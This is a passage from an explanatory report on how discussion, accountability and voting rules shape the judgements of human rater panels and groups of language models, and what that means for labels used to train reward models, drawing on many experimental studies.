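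Groups of models found it more acceptable than individual models did to harm someone directly, as in the footbridge dilemma. Discussion multiplied the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 1.8. All six models shifted in this direction, although GPT-4.1 did so significantly only in groups of three. Discussion did not significantly change ratings when the harm was indirect, as in the trolley dilemma.

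The reasons seem to vary by model. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more willing to break a rule when this would do more good. Groups of Llama 3.3 did too, but they also became more favourable to some decisions with worse overall outcomes, which concern for the greater good can't explain.

The researchers also used a questionnaire that distinguishes equal concern for everyone from willingness to use harm as a means. According to the paper's text, equal concern increased when the models talked. But the printed estimates for each model show that it fell significantly in three of the six models and rose significantly in none, while willingness to harm rose in five. This discrepancy matters to a developer because a panel that has become more impartial might give better labels than a single model, but one that has only become more comfortable with harm would give worse labels.

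Copies of one model also start with much the same view, so they may raise few objections to one another's judgements. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues recommend testing whether assigning opposing positions or dissenting voices would reduce the shift. The models they used are now at least a generation old, and newer ones may behave differently. A developer can check for the shift far more easily in models than in people, because a fresh copy of a model has no memory of the discussion. The developer can have that copy judge the same cases alone and compare its answers with the panel's before using either as training data.

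## Does answering to the people affected favour efficiency or equality?

Answering to the people affected does not reliably make a judge favour either efficiency or equality. When outsiders are watching, people tend to choose equal shares even when this wastes something useful. Decision makers elected by the people they decide for seem to care more about the total, but in the main experiment on this they barely increased it.

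### Watching, justifying, choosing and meeting

A rater who compares the two answers about Ana and Ben could work under any of four conditions. First, an outsider might watch her. Second, the two families might read her reasons and decide whether she gets a bonus. Third, the families might choose her or have the power to dismiss her. Fourth, she might meet them. A mayor faces all four at once, because journalists watch her, residents demand explanations, voters can remove her, and she runs into residents in the street. A developer could arrange each condition separately, and they seem to have different effects.

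Watching and meeting don't make her accountable by themselves, because they give nobody the power to reward or penalise her.

### When do people think harder, and when do they conform?

Having to justify a judgement can make people think more carefully, but it can also lead them to say what their audience wants to hear. Hall (2015) cites a 1999 research review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock as evidence that accountability weakens some biases and strengthens others.

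*Summer Reading*, a City Ethics article on government ethics, lists Tetlock's conditions for more open-minded thought. Before people form an opinion, they must learn that they will be accountable to an audience. They must not know the audience's views, and they must believe that the audience is well informed and interested in accuracy. Lerner and Tetlock add that it helps if the audience cares more about how people decide than about what they decide.

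Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people for their views on four political issues, including capital punishment and university tuition fees. Some answered in confidence. Others expected to justify their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant. The researchers described this person as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Participants also wrote down their thoughts on each issue, either before or after giving their opinion.

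The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Someone who simply called capital punishment barbaric scored 1. Someone torn between disgust at some crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scored 3. Someone who compared the viewpoints of victims and criminals, and then supported the death penalty only under certain conditions, scored 5.

The results supported three predictions. People who knew the other person's views shifted their own towards them. People who didn't know those views thought in more complex ways, but only if they wrote down their thoughts before committing themselves. People who had already given an opinion mostly thought of reasons to defend it. But the complexity score measures how many sides of an issue people considered and how well they connected them, so a high score doesn't mean a better answer.

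In *Do the Right Thing*, accountable agency staff in a simulated meeting about an advertisement sometimes conformed by emphasising information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even when other information was more accurate.

Ana's and Ben's families would be a poor audience by Tetlock's conditions. The rater can easily guess what each family wants, and each cares more about the hours than about her reasoning. She can't fully please both, so she would probably choose the equal split, which is the easiest answer to defend to both. If only Ana's family reviewed the rater's work, she would have a reason to choose the larger total, but only because it suits that family.

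### Outsiders who reward waste

*When Waste Pays* (2019) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,095 participants and a replication with 300. In the first two experiments, people favoured equal but inefficient allocations more when others with no stake in the outcome were watching. This held even with real money and when the efficient allocation would have made one person better off and nobody worse off. In the tuition example, each child could already have five hours when the tutor offers two free hours that only Ana can attend. Turning them down would keep the children's hours equal without helping Ben.

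In the third experiment, observers gave favourable evaluations and money to allocators who had made the inefficient choice. The allocators were therefore in effect accountable to people whom the decision didn't affect. If a developer published raters' names and choices, it might get more equal and more wasteful judgements, even if Ana's and Ben's families wanted neither.

### The reluctance to choose who gets more

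People also waste things when their choices are anonymous. In *Not Taking Responsibility*, Gordon-Hecker, Rosensaft-Eshel and colleagues (2017) asked people to give a prize to one of two equally deserving employees or discard it. In one version, participants put their unsigned answers in a sealed box, so even the researchers couldn't tell who had chosen what. Some participants had to pick the winner themselves, while others could leave the choice to a lottery.

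| What people had to give | Discarded it when they had to pick the person | Discarded it when they could use a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Employee prize (imagined) | 36% (8 of 22) | 5% (1 of 22) |
| Employee prize (imagined, sealed box) | 28% (25 of 88) | 8% (7 of 90) |
| Software upgrade for one of two students (imagined) | 37% (11 of 30) | 16% (5 of 32) |
| Real café voucher | 52% (12 of 23) | 0% (0 of 21) |
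| All four | 34% (56 of 163) | 8% (13 of 165) |

The difference for the software upgrade falls just short of statistical significance, but the overall pattern is clear. Gordon-Hecker and colleagues conclude that deciding who gets less bothers people more than the unequal outcome itself.

A dislike of choosing between identical options can't explain the results. When the two computers belonged to the whole laboratory rather than to particular students, only 2 of 65 people discarded the upgrade. People were also willing to treat others unequally when they had a reason. The café voucher was a prize in a trivia contest, and when one contestant had scored higher than the other, none of the 52 participants discarded it.

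This makes it harder to apply the finding to the tuition case. Ana and Ben may be equally deserving, but Ana would gain three times as much from each hour, and some raters would consider that reason enough to favour her. Raters who disagreed might prefer any response that avoids choosing between Ana and Ben, such as telling the parents to draw lots.

In *Waste management*, Choshen-Hillel, Shaw and Caruso (2015) attribute such waste to people's fear of appearing partial. In six studies, allocators were more willing to create inequality to avoid waste when the inequality left them with less. Choshen-Hillel and colleagues give an example elsewhere of a laboratory with a new computer that only one student can use. Heather, a student with an ordinary computer, should be more willing than the laboratory's manager to let her colleague Jane have it, because the manager might seem to be favouring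 Jane, while nobody can accuse Heather of favouring herself.

Raters, like the manager, have no share to give up, so on this account they should be especially reluctant to choose an unequal answer. But more than a quarter of people still discarded the prize when the sealed box prevented anyone else from seeing them as partial. Some of them may have wanted to seem fair to themselves.

### When recipients can reward or punish

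Schmidt and Trautmann (2019), in *Implementing (Un)fair Procedures?*, let recipients reward or punish the person who decided their payments. In each group of three, an allocator gave €8 to one recipient and €2 to the other. Each recipient could then spend up to 40 cents to raise or lower the allocator's own €5 by up to €2. The allocators knew nothing about the recipients except their answers to five political questions.

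The prospect of punishment did not make the allocators impartial. In groups where one recipient's political answers were closer to the allocator's, that recipient got the €8 in 25 of 28 cases. When the researchers showed everyone's political answers to the whole group, so that recipients could spot favouritism, the closer recipient got the €8 in 30 of 32 cases.

Allocators expected recipients to prefer a lottery. If they chose the winner themselves, they expected the winner to add 83 cents to the allocator's pay and the loser to deduct 83 cents, for no net gain. If a computer chose at random, they expected the winner to add 39 cents and the loser to add 11 cents. When they could publicly hand the decision to a lottery for free, 70% did so, but only 20% were willing to pay €1 for it.

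Letting recipients see what the allocator did had its clearest effect in another version, where allocators could decline to see the political answers. 12.5% of allocators declined when recipients wouldn't find out, compared with 52.3% when they would.

The recipients always shared €10, so this experiment can't show whether accountability makes people favour efficiency. But it suggests that people who answer to recipients want to look impartial, and that some will give up information to do so. Political opinions were irrelevant to who should get the €8, so people lost nothing by ignoring them. A rater who refused to learn how much each child would gain from an hour might look equally impartial, but she couldn't know which answer had the larger total.

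Allocators may also be wrong about what recipients want. In research that Bownds (2016) quotes on a blog, the average recipient was happier with more money from an unfair procedure than with less money from a fair one. Allocators had predicted the opposite, apparently because a procedure's fairness is more noticeable before the money is given out than afterwards. Gordon-Hecker and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recipients thought random allocation was unfair, while allocators thought it was fair. A rater who used a lottery to please the families could therefore disappoint both families.

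### Do elected decision makers produce more?

*The Social Preferences of Democratically Elected Decision Makers* (Gaudeul and Keser, 2017) offers the strongest support for the idea that answering to people favours efficiency. The researchers put 258 participants in Göttingen into groups of six. Half of each group became decision makers, and each made investment decisions for themselves and one recipient. The researchers selected them by chance, by their score in a maths test or by a vote within the group. Voters saw how the candidates had described their own personalities, and in some groups they also saw who had done well in the test.

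Each decision maker had 100 units of money and chose how much to invest, I, in 16 different situations. The payoffs were:

Decision maker = k(100 − I) + smI

Recipient = (1 − k)(100 − I) + (1 − s)mI

Here m is the number by which the investment multiplies the money (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2), and s is the decision maker's share of the return (40% or 60%). The uninvested money goes to the decision maker if k is 1 and to the recipient if k is 0. Adding the two payoffs gives:

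Total = 100 + (m − 1)I

The efficient choice is therefore to invest everything when m is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1. When m is exactly 1, the total is always 100, so the averages in the table's last column exclude those situations. Perfectly efficient choices would have produced an average of 150.

| How the decision makers got the role | Their own share | Average total |
|---|---|---|
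| Chance | 63.4% | 127.7 |
| Maths score | 63.7% | 129.5 |
| Vote | 61.1% | 130.5 |
| Vote, with maths results shown | 59.6% | 131.8 |

Elected decision makers took about three percentage points less for themselves, and the total was about 2.6 units (2%) higher. This increase was narrowly significant in some statistical tests and narrowly missed significance in others, and Gaudeul and Keser conclude that elections did not reliably increase efficiency.

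They also estimated how much weight people gave to their own payoff, the total and the gap between the two payoffs. Elected decision makers gave more weight to the total, perhaps less to their own payoff, and about the same to the gap.

Elected decision makers still produced little more than the others because generosity sometimes conflicted with efficiency. For example, when m is 0.5, k is 1 and s is 40%, a decision maker who invests nothing keeps 100 and the recipient gets nothing. Investing everything gives the decision maker 20 and the recipient 30, which is more equal but halves the total. In such cases, elected decision makers tended to invest more than the others did. When the uninvested money went to the recipient instead, they tended to invest less, which was both generous and efficient. Like Heather, they seem to have accepted an unequal outcome more easily when they were the ones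 who got less.

Raters have no payoff of their own, so they couldn't give up a larger total out of generosity in this way. Elected raters might therefore favour efficiency more consistently than these decision makers did. But the election may have affected the decision makers partly by making them feel closer to the people they were deciding for. Those who were elected were more likely to say they had something in common with the other participants and to approve of how they had got the role.

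The experiment also didn't test accountability in the strict sense, because recipients couldn't reward or penalise a decision maker afterwards. Participants voted once, before any decisions, and candidates could neither make promises nor stand again. The results therefore show how being elected affects people who can't lose the position.

Giving the people affected the power to dismiss a rater could have a different effect. Gersen and Stephenson, in *Over-Accountability*, discuss how answering to voters can distort officials' decisions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that US presidential elections give candidates an incentive to compete for the median voter. If the people affected could dismiss a rater by majority vote, she would have a reason to choose whatever suited most of them, which might be neither the answer with the largest total benefit nor the most equal one.

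### Meeting the recipients

In the Lyon experiment, much of the move towards equality disappeared when people decided for a group they hadn't talked to. Konow, Saijo and Akai also found that people are more egalitarian towards those they have met (*Equity versus Equality*, 2020). Participants divided a fixed amount after working on a task. Spectators, who had nothing to gain, favoured proportional equity. People who shared the money with an anonymous recipient chose a split between proportional and equal shares. Those who had met and talked to their recipients shared more equally with them, but treated everyone else more selfishly.

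An ordinary rater is most like a spectator. If Ben's family had paid four fifths of the cost, proportional equity would produce a total gain of only 14 marks, less than the equal split would produce. Even perfectly impartial people can choose the least efficient answer.

The people who met their recipients were dividing money they could have kept, so raters might react differently to meeting the people affected. If they reacted the same way, they would favour the few families they had met over the many users they would never meet.

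(Konow has also written about an "accountability principle", which is a different idea. It holds that people's shares should depend on what they can control, such as their effort, and has nothing to do with answering to anyone.)

### Would the families reward the largest total?

The argument that accountability leads to efficiency assumes that the people affected will reward a judge for increasing the total. But Ben gains nothing from Ana's marks. The rater's incentive depends on what each family pays her for, as three invented bonus schemes show:

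| Each family pays the rater | All ten hours to Ana | Five hours each | Equal gains in marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 for every mark its child gains | £30 | £20 | £15 |
| £10 if its child gets at least half the hours | £10 | £20 | £10 |
| £10 if its child gains at least as many marks as the other | £10 | £10 | £20 |

The rater is equally accountable in all three schemes, but each rewards a different answer most. Only the first rewards efficiency, and it does so because Ben's family cannot penalise the rater when Ben gets nothing.

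Harsanyi's argument makes a better case for efficiency, if the families judge the rule before they know whose child would benefit. If each family is equally likely to have the child who learns faster, its expected gain is 15 marks when all the hours go to that child and 10 when the children share them equally. Future chatbot users are in a similar position, since most of them can't know which side of a dispute they will be on. But some would want protection against the worst outcome, as did the groups who chose a guaranteed minimum before they knew their own incomes.

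None of these experiments tested the claim directly. A direct test would need judges with no stake, a choice between a larger total and an equal split, and recipients who could reward or penalise the judge afterwards. Until someone runs that experiment, a developer shouldn't expect judges to make more efficient judgements when they answer to the people affected.

### What could a rater answer for?

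Making raters accountable for their verdicts gives them a reason to guess what the reviewer wants. OpenAI may have given applicants such a reason by counting it against them if they agreed with the researchers too rarely. The developer might not notice, because people can change what they say without changing what they think. A US National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes this from a real change of mind. It also distinguishes audiences that care about how a conclusion was reached from those that care whether it is accurate.

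A developer could hold raters accountable for accuracy on factual questions. If a rater says that an hour of tuition would help Ana three times as much as it would help Ben, a reviewer could check whether anything in the conversation supports that claim. The question of how to divide the hours has no answer key, so it makes more sense to hold raters accountable for their process. They could have to show that they read both responses, identified everyone affected and considered what each person would gain or lose. The developer could also test for partiality by swapping the children's names and presenting the case again some weeks later. A rater who favoured Ana both times, whichever child learned faster, would have to explain why.

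The families could help without judging the verdict. They know things the rater doesn't, such as whether Ben is about to fail, and could point out mistakes in her reasons. A reviewer with no stake, whose views the rater doesn't know, could then decide on the bonus. This would come closer to Tetlock's conditions than letting the families decide. But most laboratory experiments on accountability have lasted a single session, and raters who work for the same reviewer for weeks would probably learn what that reviewer likes.

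To measure the effect of a discussion, developers need raters to vote privately before it, but Tetlock and colleagues found that people who commit to a position first tend to spend their effort defending it. Raters who will have to justify their choices should therefore write down the arguments on both sides, then vote, and only then hear what the rest of the panel thinks.

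## How can a panel's verdict differ from what its members think?

A panel's verdict depends on both its members' opinions and how the group combines them. Even if nobody changes their mind, a panel can therefore favour a response more strongly than its members do, or choose one that most of them privately rejected.

### Turning private views into a verdict

A social decision scheme is a rule that links the mix of private views in a group to the group's verdict. J. H. Davis proposed the idea in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973), as part of a theory that predicts the distribution of group decisions from members' individual preferences. Stasser (1999), in *A primer of social decision scheme theory*, lists the theory's basic elements, which include the members' preferences, the mixes of preferences a group can contain, and the pattern of influence that leads from each mix to a decision.

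With five raters and two responses, there are six possible mixes, from five members who prefer A to none. A scheme gives the probability of a verdict for A in each of them, so that:

P(verdict for A) = sum over k = 0 to 5 of P(k members prefer A) × P(verdict for A when k members prefer it)

Suppose 60% of raters privately prefer A to B, and the developer forms panels of five at random. The table compares three schemes. Under the proportional scheme, the panel adopts the view of one member picked at random, perhaps whoever speaks first. Under the majority scheme, A wins with at least three votes. In the last column, arguments for B are more persuasive, so A wins only if at least four members favoured it from the start.

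| Members who privately prefer A | Share of panels | Chance of a verdict for A: proportional | Majority | A needs four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All panels | 100% | 60% | 68% | 34% |
| Reward gap | | 0.41 for A | 0.77 for A | 0.68 for B |

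The last row applies the Bradley-Terry formula. Single votes favour A 60% of the time, so a reward model trained on them would fit best with a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 between the two scores. Majority verdicts favour A 68% of the time, which raises the gap to 0.77. Nobody has changed their mind, but the preference the model learns is nearly twice as strong. A developer would rarely send one comparison to many panels, but a reward model learns from thousands of similar comparisons, so the same exaggeration would build up across them.

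Larger panels exaggerate more. With 15 members, majority verdicts favour A about 79% of the time, and the gap is 1.31. Discarding disputed cases has a similar effect. If the developer kept only verdicts from five-person panels that were unanimous from the start, 88% would favour A, and the gap would be 2.03.

Majority voting doesn't change which of two responses scores higher, but it can widen the gap between them. Because each response gets only one score, a wider gap on one quality makes that quality count for more against the others. This would matter most if the developer sent only disputed comparisons to panels and used single votes for the rest. The qualities people disagree about would then carry nearly twice the weight that people's votes justify.

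The extra certainty is welcome when A is demonstrably right. The Cognition and Culture blog post *Long live the majority* explains that a majority rule describes the results of many group experiments, but not those with mathematical or logical problems. In those experiments, one member who has the right answer and can justify it is usually enough for the group to adopt it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". If 60% of raters knew the right answer, 99% of five-person panels would include at least one who did.

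Decision schemes also show when a panel will exaggerate a bias that its members share. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996) used them in *Bias in Judgment* and concluded that whether a group is less biased than individuals depends on its size, its members' initial judgements, the kind and strength of the bias and, above all, how the group reaches its judgement.

For example, suppose a confident tone, which ought to be irrelevant, makes 10 more raters in every 100 prefer A. If private support rises from 50% to 60%, majority verdicts for A rise from 50% to 68%, so the tone biases panels more than individuals. It biases panels less when private support rises from 85% to 95%, because verdicts for A rise only from 97% to just under 100%. *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries* (1999) makes the same point about trials, arguing that information jurors ought to ignore can be expected to sway juries less than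 single jurors only in relatively extreme cases. If a developer sends panels the closest comparisons, majority voting will therefore make a shared bias worse.

### Which members decide?

A developer who knew that every panel used a simple majority could work backwards from 68% to 60%. But groups that are free to talk don't follow such a simple rule. Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, put 130 people into groups of five at Harvard Business School and estimated how much each member's private view counted towards the group's decision.

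The groups faced two tasks with no right answer. In the first, a stranger sent the group up to ten tokens, and the group decided how many to send back. The researchers tripled whatever either side sent. In the second, the group made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6.00 or $4.80, and a riskier one, which paid $11.50 or $0.30. Members first privately recorded what they would choose for the whole group, and one of these choices had a 50% chance of counting instead of the group's. The research assistant then left the room, and the group talked and reached a decision however it liked. People later moved to new groups and repeated both tasks.

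The table ranks the five members by their private choices. The lowest-ranked member returned the fewest tokens relative to the gift, or chose the safer lottery least often. A weight of 0.35 means that when that member's private choice was one unit higher, the group's decision was 0.35 units higher on average.

| Member's private choice | Weight in the gift task | Weight in the lottery task |
|---|---|---|
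| Lowest | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second lowest | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Middle (the median) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second highest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0.06 | 0.21 |

In the gift task, the groups largely ignored the members at the two extremes and gave similar weight to the three in between. In the lottery task, the most cautious member also had some influence. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that arguments for caution may be especially persuasive. The estimates are rough, with a margin of error of at least 0.2 either way for the three middle members, but the researchers could reject both the possibility that all five members count equally and the possibility that only the median counts.

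They relate the pattern to a bargaining model. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a decision, which passes if at least three of the five accept it. Everyone would rather settle sooner than later. Very impatient members accept any proposal, so the group's decision is on average the mean of their private views. Very patient members hold out for the median. When patience is moderate, members close to the median can get their own preference accepted, while those with extreme views have to compromise. The researchers did not measure anyone's patience, so the results fit the model but don't really test it. Still, the model suggests that raters in a hurry would give more influence to whoever happens to speak first.

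The same experiment shows that the way a group combines its members' opinions can look like a change of mind. On average, individuals returned 3.86 tokens fewer than they had received, while groups returned 4.31 fewer. Earlier researchers had called a difference like this a "selfish shift". But the groups' decisions did not differ significantly from those of their median members, who returned 4.21 fewer on average. A few very generous people had raised the individual average but had little influence on the groups' decisions.

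The same could happen with ratings. If five raters score an answer 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9, their mean is 5. A group that discounts the 9 will settle close to 4, and someone who compares that verdict with the mean may conclude that discussion makes people harsher. Researchers should therefore compare a panel's verdict with the median as well as the mean. This effect would not change anyone's private views, so it could also explain why people in the Munich experiment went back to their original moral judgements when they were alone again.

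### When the verdict moves away from the middle

For *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran over 500 mock juries with more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The juries awarded systematically higher damages than their median members had favoured before deliberating.

Schkade and colleagues attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. Something similar might happen with raters if they found it easier to argue that an answer could be dangerous than that it was harmless. Panels would then reject answers that most of their members had privately considered acceptable, as in the scheme where A needs four supporters. Nobody has shown this for raters, but the most cautious member's influence in the lottery task is a reason to check for it.

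Discussion also made the juries' dollar awards more erratic, whereas in the Harvard experiment group decisions varied less than individual ones. One difference is that the Harvard tasks had a fixed range of answers, while dollar awards have no upper limit. Raters who choose between two responses, or score them out of ten, are closer to the Harvard groups in this respect. But discussion can still make ratings on a fixed scale more extreme. When the mock juries rated how severe the punishment should be, instead of naming a sum, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones.

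### Polarisation and conformity

The severity ratings are an example of group polarisation, in which discussion makes a group's view more extreme in the direction its members already leaned. If five raters give an answer harm scores of 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and all say 9 after talking, the group has polarised. Members conform when they adopt what they take to be the group's view. If the same five raters all settle on 7, they have conformed without polarising. A discussion can both reduce the spread of opinions through conformity and move their centre through polarisation.

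Ambrus and colleagues describe two long-standing explanations for shifts in one direction. According to persuasive argument theory, a group moves towards whichever side has the more convincing arguments. If all five members already lean the same way, they will mostly hear new reasons to lean further. According to social comparison theory, people want others to think well of them, so they move towards the position they think is socially desirable.

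Both explanations suggest that polarisation is most likely when members start on the same side. *Deliberation in group decisions* (Jachimowicz and Puppe, 2025) tested this in the refugee experiment described earlier. Each person first decided alone how many of ten points, worth 50 cents each, to keep. Groups of three then chatted anonymously for up to 15 minutes and voted on how much each member would keep. Finally, everyone decided alone again.

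| Type of group | Points kept, deciding alone | Group vote | Deciding alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generous (36 people) | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| All selfish (48 people) | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Mixed (132 people) | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

The selfish groups voted to keep almost two points less, and the small change in the generous groups was not statistically significant. If these like-minded groups had polarised, the selfish ones would have kept even more and the generous ones even less. The selfish groups started close to the maximum of ten, so they had little room to become more selfish, but that can't explain why they moved so far in the other direction. Most of the drop disappeared when their members decided alone again.

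Jachimowicz and Puppe preregistered the experiment but made one change after seeing the first decisions. They had planned to treat keeping five points as fair but raised this to six, which changed who counted as selfish or generous. This may have affected the comparisons between types, but it can't explain the temporary drop in what the selfish groups kept.

The chats suggest that members voted for what they could comfortably defend. Appeals to fairness were the most common kind of argument. Some selfish members hid their earlier decisions, and some groups barely discussed the matter before accepting an uncontroversial proposal. Half of the sessions required a unanimous vote. In the others the median vote decided, yet 29 of 37 groups still voted unanimously. Even when a developer allows split verdicts, a unanimous verdict may not mean that the members privately agree.

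Conformity therefore seems to require little more than a visible group position and some reason to avoid an argument. Tetlock and colleagues found that people are more likely to conform when they know their audience's opinion in advance. Conformity can also make panels without much diversity less accurate, as it did among the debate judges studied by Carro and colleagues.

Polarisation is less predictable. Jachimowicz and Puppe cite experiments in which like-minded groups became more extreme, but also one in which discussing immigration in like-minded groups reduced polarisation. Their own result suggests that a widely shared norm can outweigh a group's initial lean. Everyone in the selfish groups knew that keeping nearly all the money would look bad, whereas mock jurors who wanted a severe punishment had no obvious norm against it.

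Panels in AI training may well be like-minded. OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its researchers, so the raters it selected were also likely to agree with one another. If a panel shares a view that no norm discourages, such as that longer answers are more helpful, its members may hear only arguments for that view. Adding a rater with a different view, or asking one member to argue the other side, would give the panel at least some counterarguments.

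### What do people do after the group overrules them?

People who lose an argument in a group may accept the result, go back to their original view or try to compensate for the group's decision. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023), in *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?*, found some evidence of such compensation among 282 people in Cologne.

Some participants chatted in pairs for up to five minutes about how much money to take from a recipient. Each could take up to €5, and every euro taken cost the recipient €1.20. Unless both entered the same amount, neither they nor the recipient received anything. Other participants decided alone and spent the five minutes writing about their reasons. About half the participants knew the recipient was a charity for children with cancer, and the rest knew only that it was some kind of association. Afterwards, everyone could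 privately donate part of their €4 attendance fee to the same recipient.

Pairs and individuals took similar amounts, but people who had decided in pairs donated more afterwards, an average of €0.49 compared with €0.30. The researchers randomly assigned people to the two conditions, so this is good evidence that making a group decision affected what they did next.

To find out why, the researchers had an assistant compare each person's first proposal in the chat with the amount the pair agreed on:

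| First proposal compared with the agreed amount | People | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Take less from the recipient | 29 | €1.05 |
| The same, or no proposal | 133 | €0.44 |
| Take more from the recipient | 28 | €0.18 |

Doerrenberg and Feldhaus conclude that the 29 people who had wanted to take less donated more to make up for their pair's decision. But the study didn't randomly assign who was overruled. People who want to take less from a charity are presumably more generous, and might have donated more anyway.

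Compensation by these 29 people can't explain the whole difference. The 190 people in pairs would have given about €36 less if they had donated as little as those who decided alone, but the 29 gave only about €30 between them. Even if the 29 would otherwise have given nothing, at least €6 of the difference must have come from people who had not argued for taking less, or from chance.

Other research suggests the opposite. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus cite three earlier studies in which people later imitated their group's decision. Private choices in the Harvard experiment also moved towards the previous group's decision. In the lottery task, people closed roughly 40% of the gap between their own choice and the group's, even though they had since joined a new group. The most cautious and least cautious members accounted for most of the movement. Some of this movement may have been chance, because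 people whose first choice is unusually extreme tend to choose more moderately next time, and no comparison group repeated the lotteries without a discussion in between.

The conflict may be partly due to the kind of decision that came next. In Cologne, the donation went to the same recipient, so it could directly offset what the pair had taken. At Harvard, the next lottery was a new decision that could not undo the previous one. A rater who moves on to an unrelated comparison is much like the Harvard participants. But a rater who has just lost an argument over Ana and Ben, and then rates another answer to the same parent, could compensate. Developers could reduce this risk by putting unrelated cases between related ones.

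### Which label should train the reward model?

A panel can supply three kinds of label: the members' private votes before discussion, the panel's verdict, and the members' private votes afterwards. The table uses the earlier case, in which 60% of raters initially prefer A and panels of five follow their majority. It compares the reward gaps when nobody changes their mind with the gaps when every minority sincerely adopts the majority's view.

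| Label | Gap if nobody changes their mind | Gap if minorities adopt the majority's view | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private before | 0.41 | 0.41 | How raters divide before they hear one another |
| Collective | 0.77 | 0.77 | How raters divide, mixed with how panels combine their views |
| Private after | 0.41 | 0.77 | How raters divide once they have heard the arguments |

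The verdicts are identical in both cases, so only the private votes can show whether discussion has persuaded anyone. The change in Lyon partly reversed once people joined new groups, so a private vote some days later would be better evidence than one taken straight after the discussion.

Votes taken before discussion suit a developer who wants to know how a community divides. They are also the only labels free of the group's influence, so the developer can treat them as independent evidence when training the reward model. But they include any misreadings that another panel member could have pointed out.

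Votes taken after discussion seem the best choice for factual questions, as the results of Navajas and colleagues suggest, provided that discussion improves accuracy on test cases with known answers. But if four members have adopted the fifth's view, a developer who enters the votes as five independent labels will give that panel too much weight.

Using the collective verdict makes sense if the developer has given the panel the authority to decide. Even then, the members have decided only which response should win, not that the reward model should assign almost twice as much confidence to it. The developer could use the verdict to set the ranking and the private votes to set the size of the reward gap. This is straightforward when a panel splits three to two for A and its verdict is A, because the majority vote and the verdict both favour A.

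Deciding whether to treat a verdict as binding is harder when it goes against what most members privately think, which can happen when one side has the more persuasive arguments. If most members still privately prefer A after agreeing on B, the developer could ask them why. They may have decided that B is the answer they can best justify to others, which is a legitimate reason for a body with authority to choose it. If they say they only wanted to finish, the developer has little reason to treat the verdict as binding.

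## What happens when real communities deliberate about real resources and rules?

Groups that deliberate about real money often accept the outcome more readily, and they sometimes make better choices. But few field studies separate the effect of discussion from the effect of simply being consulted. "Better" can also mean a larger total, a more equal split or the choice local people would make.

### Five people and a shared fund

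Grillos, in *Participation improves collective decisions (when it involves deliberation)*, reports a laboratory experiment with 570 people in Nairobi. The laboratory recruits mainly from Kibera, a poor settlement in the city. The participants were 34 years old on average and had ten years of schooling. About three quarters had recently joined in a collective effort in their community, such as a local project or fundraiser.

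Teams of five had ten minutes to earn money for a fund that they would split equally, whatever each member contributed. They could count letters, move sliders to a target number or respond to arrows on a screen. Everyone had already tried all three tasks alone for pay, so Grillos could work out which one would earn each team the most. This was the "socially optimal" choice. It would also give every member the largest share, so efficiency and equality couldn't conflict.

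For 42 teams, a random number generator picked the task. Another 36 teams took a majority vote as soon as they heard the rules. The remaining 36 had to reach a consensus, and each member began by naming a task and giving a reason for preferring it.

| | Majority vote | Discussion and consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose their most profitable task | 14 of 36 | 24 of 36 |
| The same, where another task was more popular at first | 4 of 18 | 9 of 15 |
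| Members whose team chose their own first preference | 51% | 48% |
| Members who "completely" agreed with the decision | under 60% | 85% |
| Members who called the process "completely fair" | 59% | 69% |

Voting did little better than chance at giving teams their best task, which random assignment did for about 30% of teams. The teams that talked earned 11% more than the teams with a random task and 9% more than the teams that voted. They earned more because they had chosen tasks they were good at, and they didn't work significantly harder.

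Voting probably failed because the members' preferences were a poor guide to what the team did well. Most people preferred the task they found easiest, but the easiest task was also the most profitable for only about half of them. They also didn't know how well their teammates had done. Discussion let them share what they knew, and may have persuaded some to choose by likely earnings instead of enjoyment. About 31% of the people in deliberating teams switched their preference to the team's task, compared with fewer than 20% in the other teams.

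The deliberating teams also had more time, had to give reasons and needed everyone's agreement, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. Perhaps a vote would have worked just as well if the members had first seen one another's practice scores. Members answered only to teammates, who couldn't penalise them, but they had a strong incentive to choose well because the whole team would share the cost of a bad choice. Raters have no shared fund at stake. The result is most relevant to comparisons where each rater knows something different and there is a right answer, such as whether a medical response is safe.

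### Ranking the neighbours

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government to compare three methods of deciding which households were poor enough to receive aid. They compared the methods in 640 neighbourhoods, which had 54 households on average. Each chosen household received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage.

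In 209 neighbourhoods, officials used a proxy means test. They recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its type of roof and whether it owned a motorbike, and put them into a formula that predicted how much the household consumed. In 214 neighbourhoods, residents ranked every household at a meeting, and those ranked poorest received the money. In the other 217, residents also ranked the households at a meeting, but officials then applied the formula to those ranked near the bottom.

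At the meetings, residents made judgements much like those raters make. A facilitator showed them cards naming two households and asked which was better off. He then hung the cards on a string that ran from "poorest" to "most well-off", and residents compared each new household with those already on the string. They nearly always reached a consensus.

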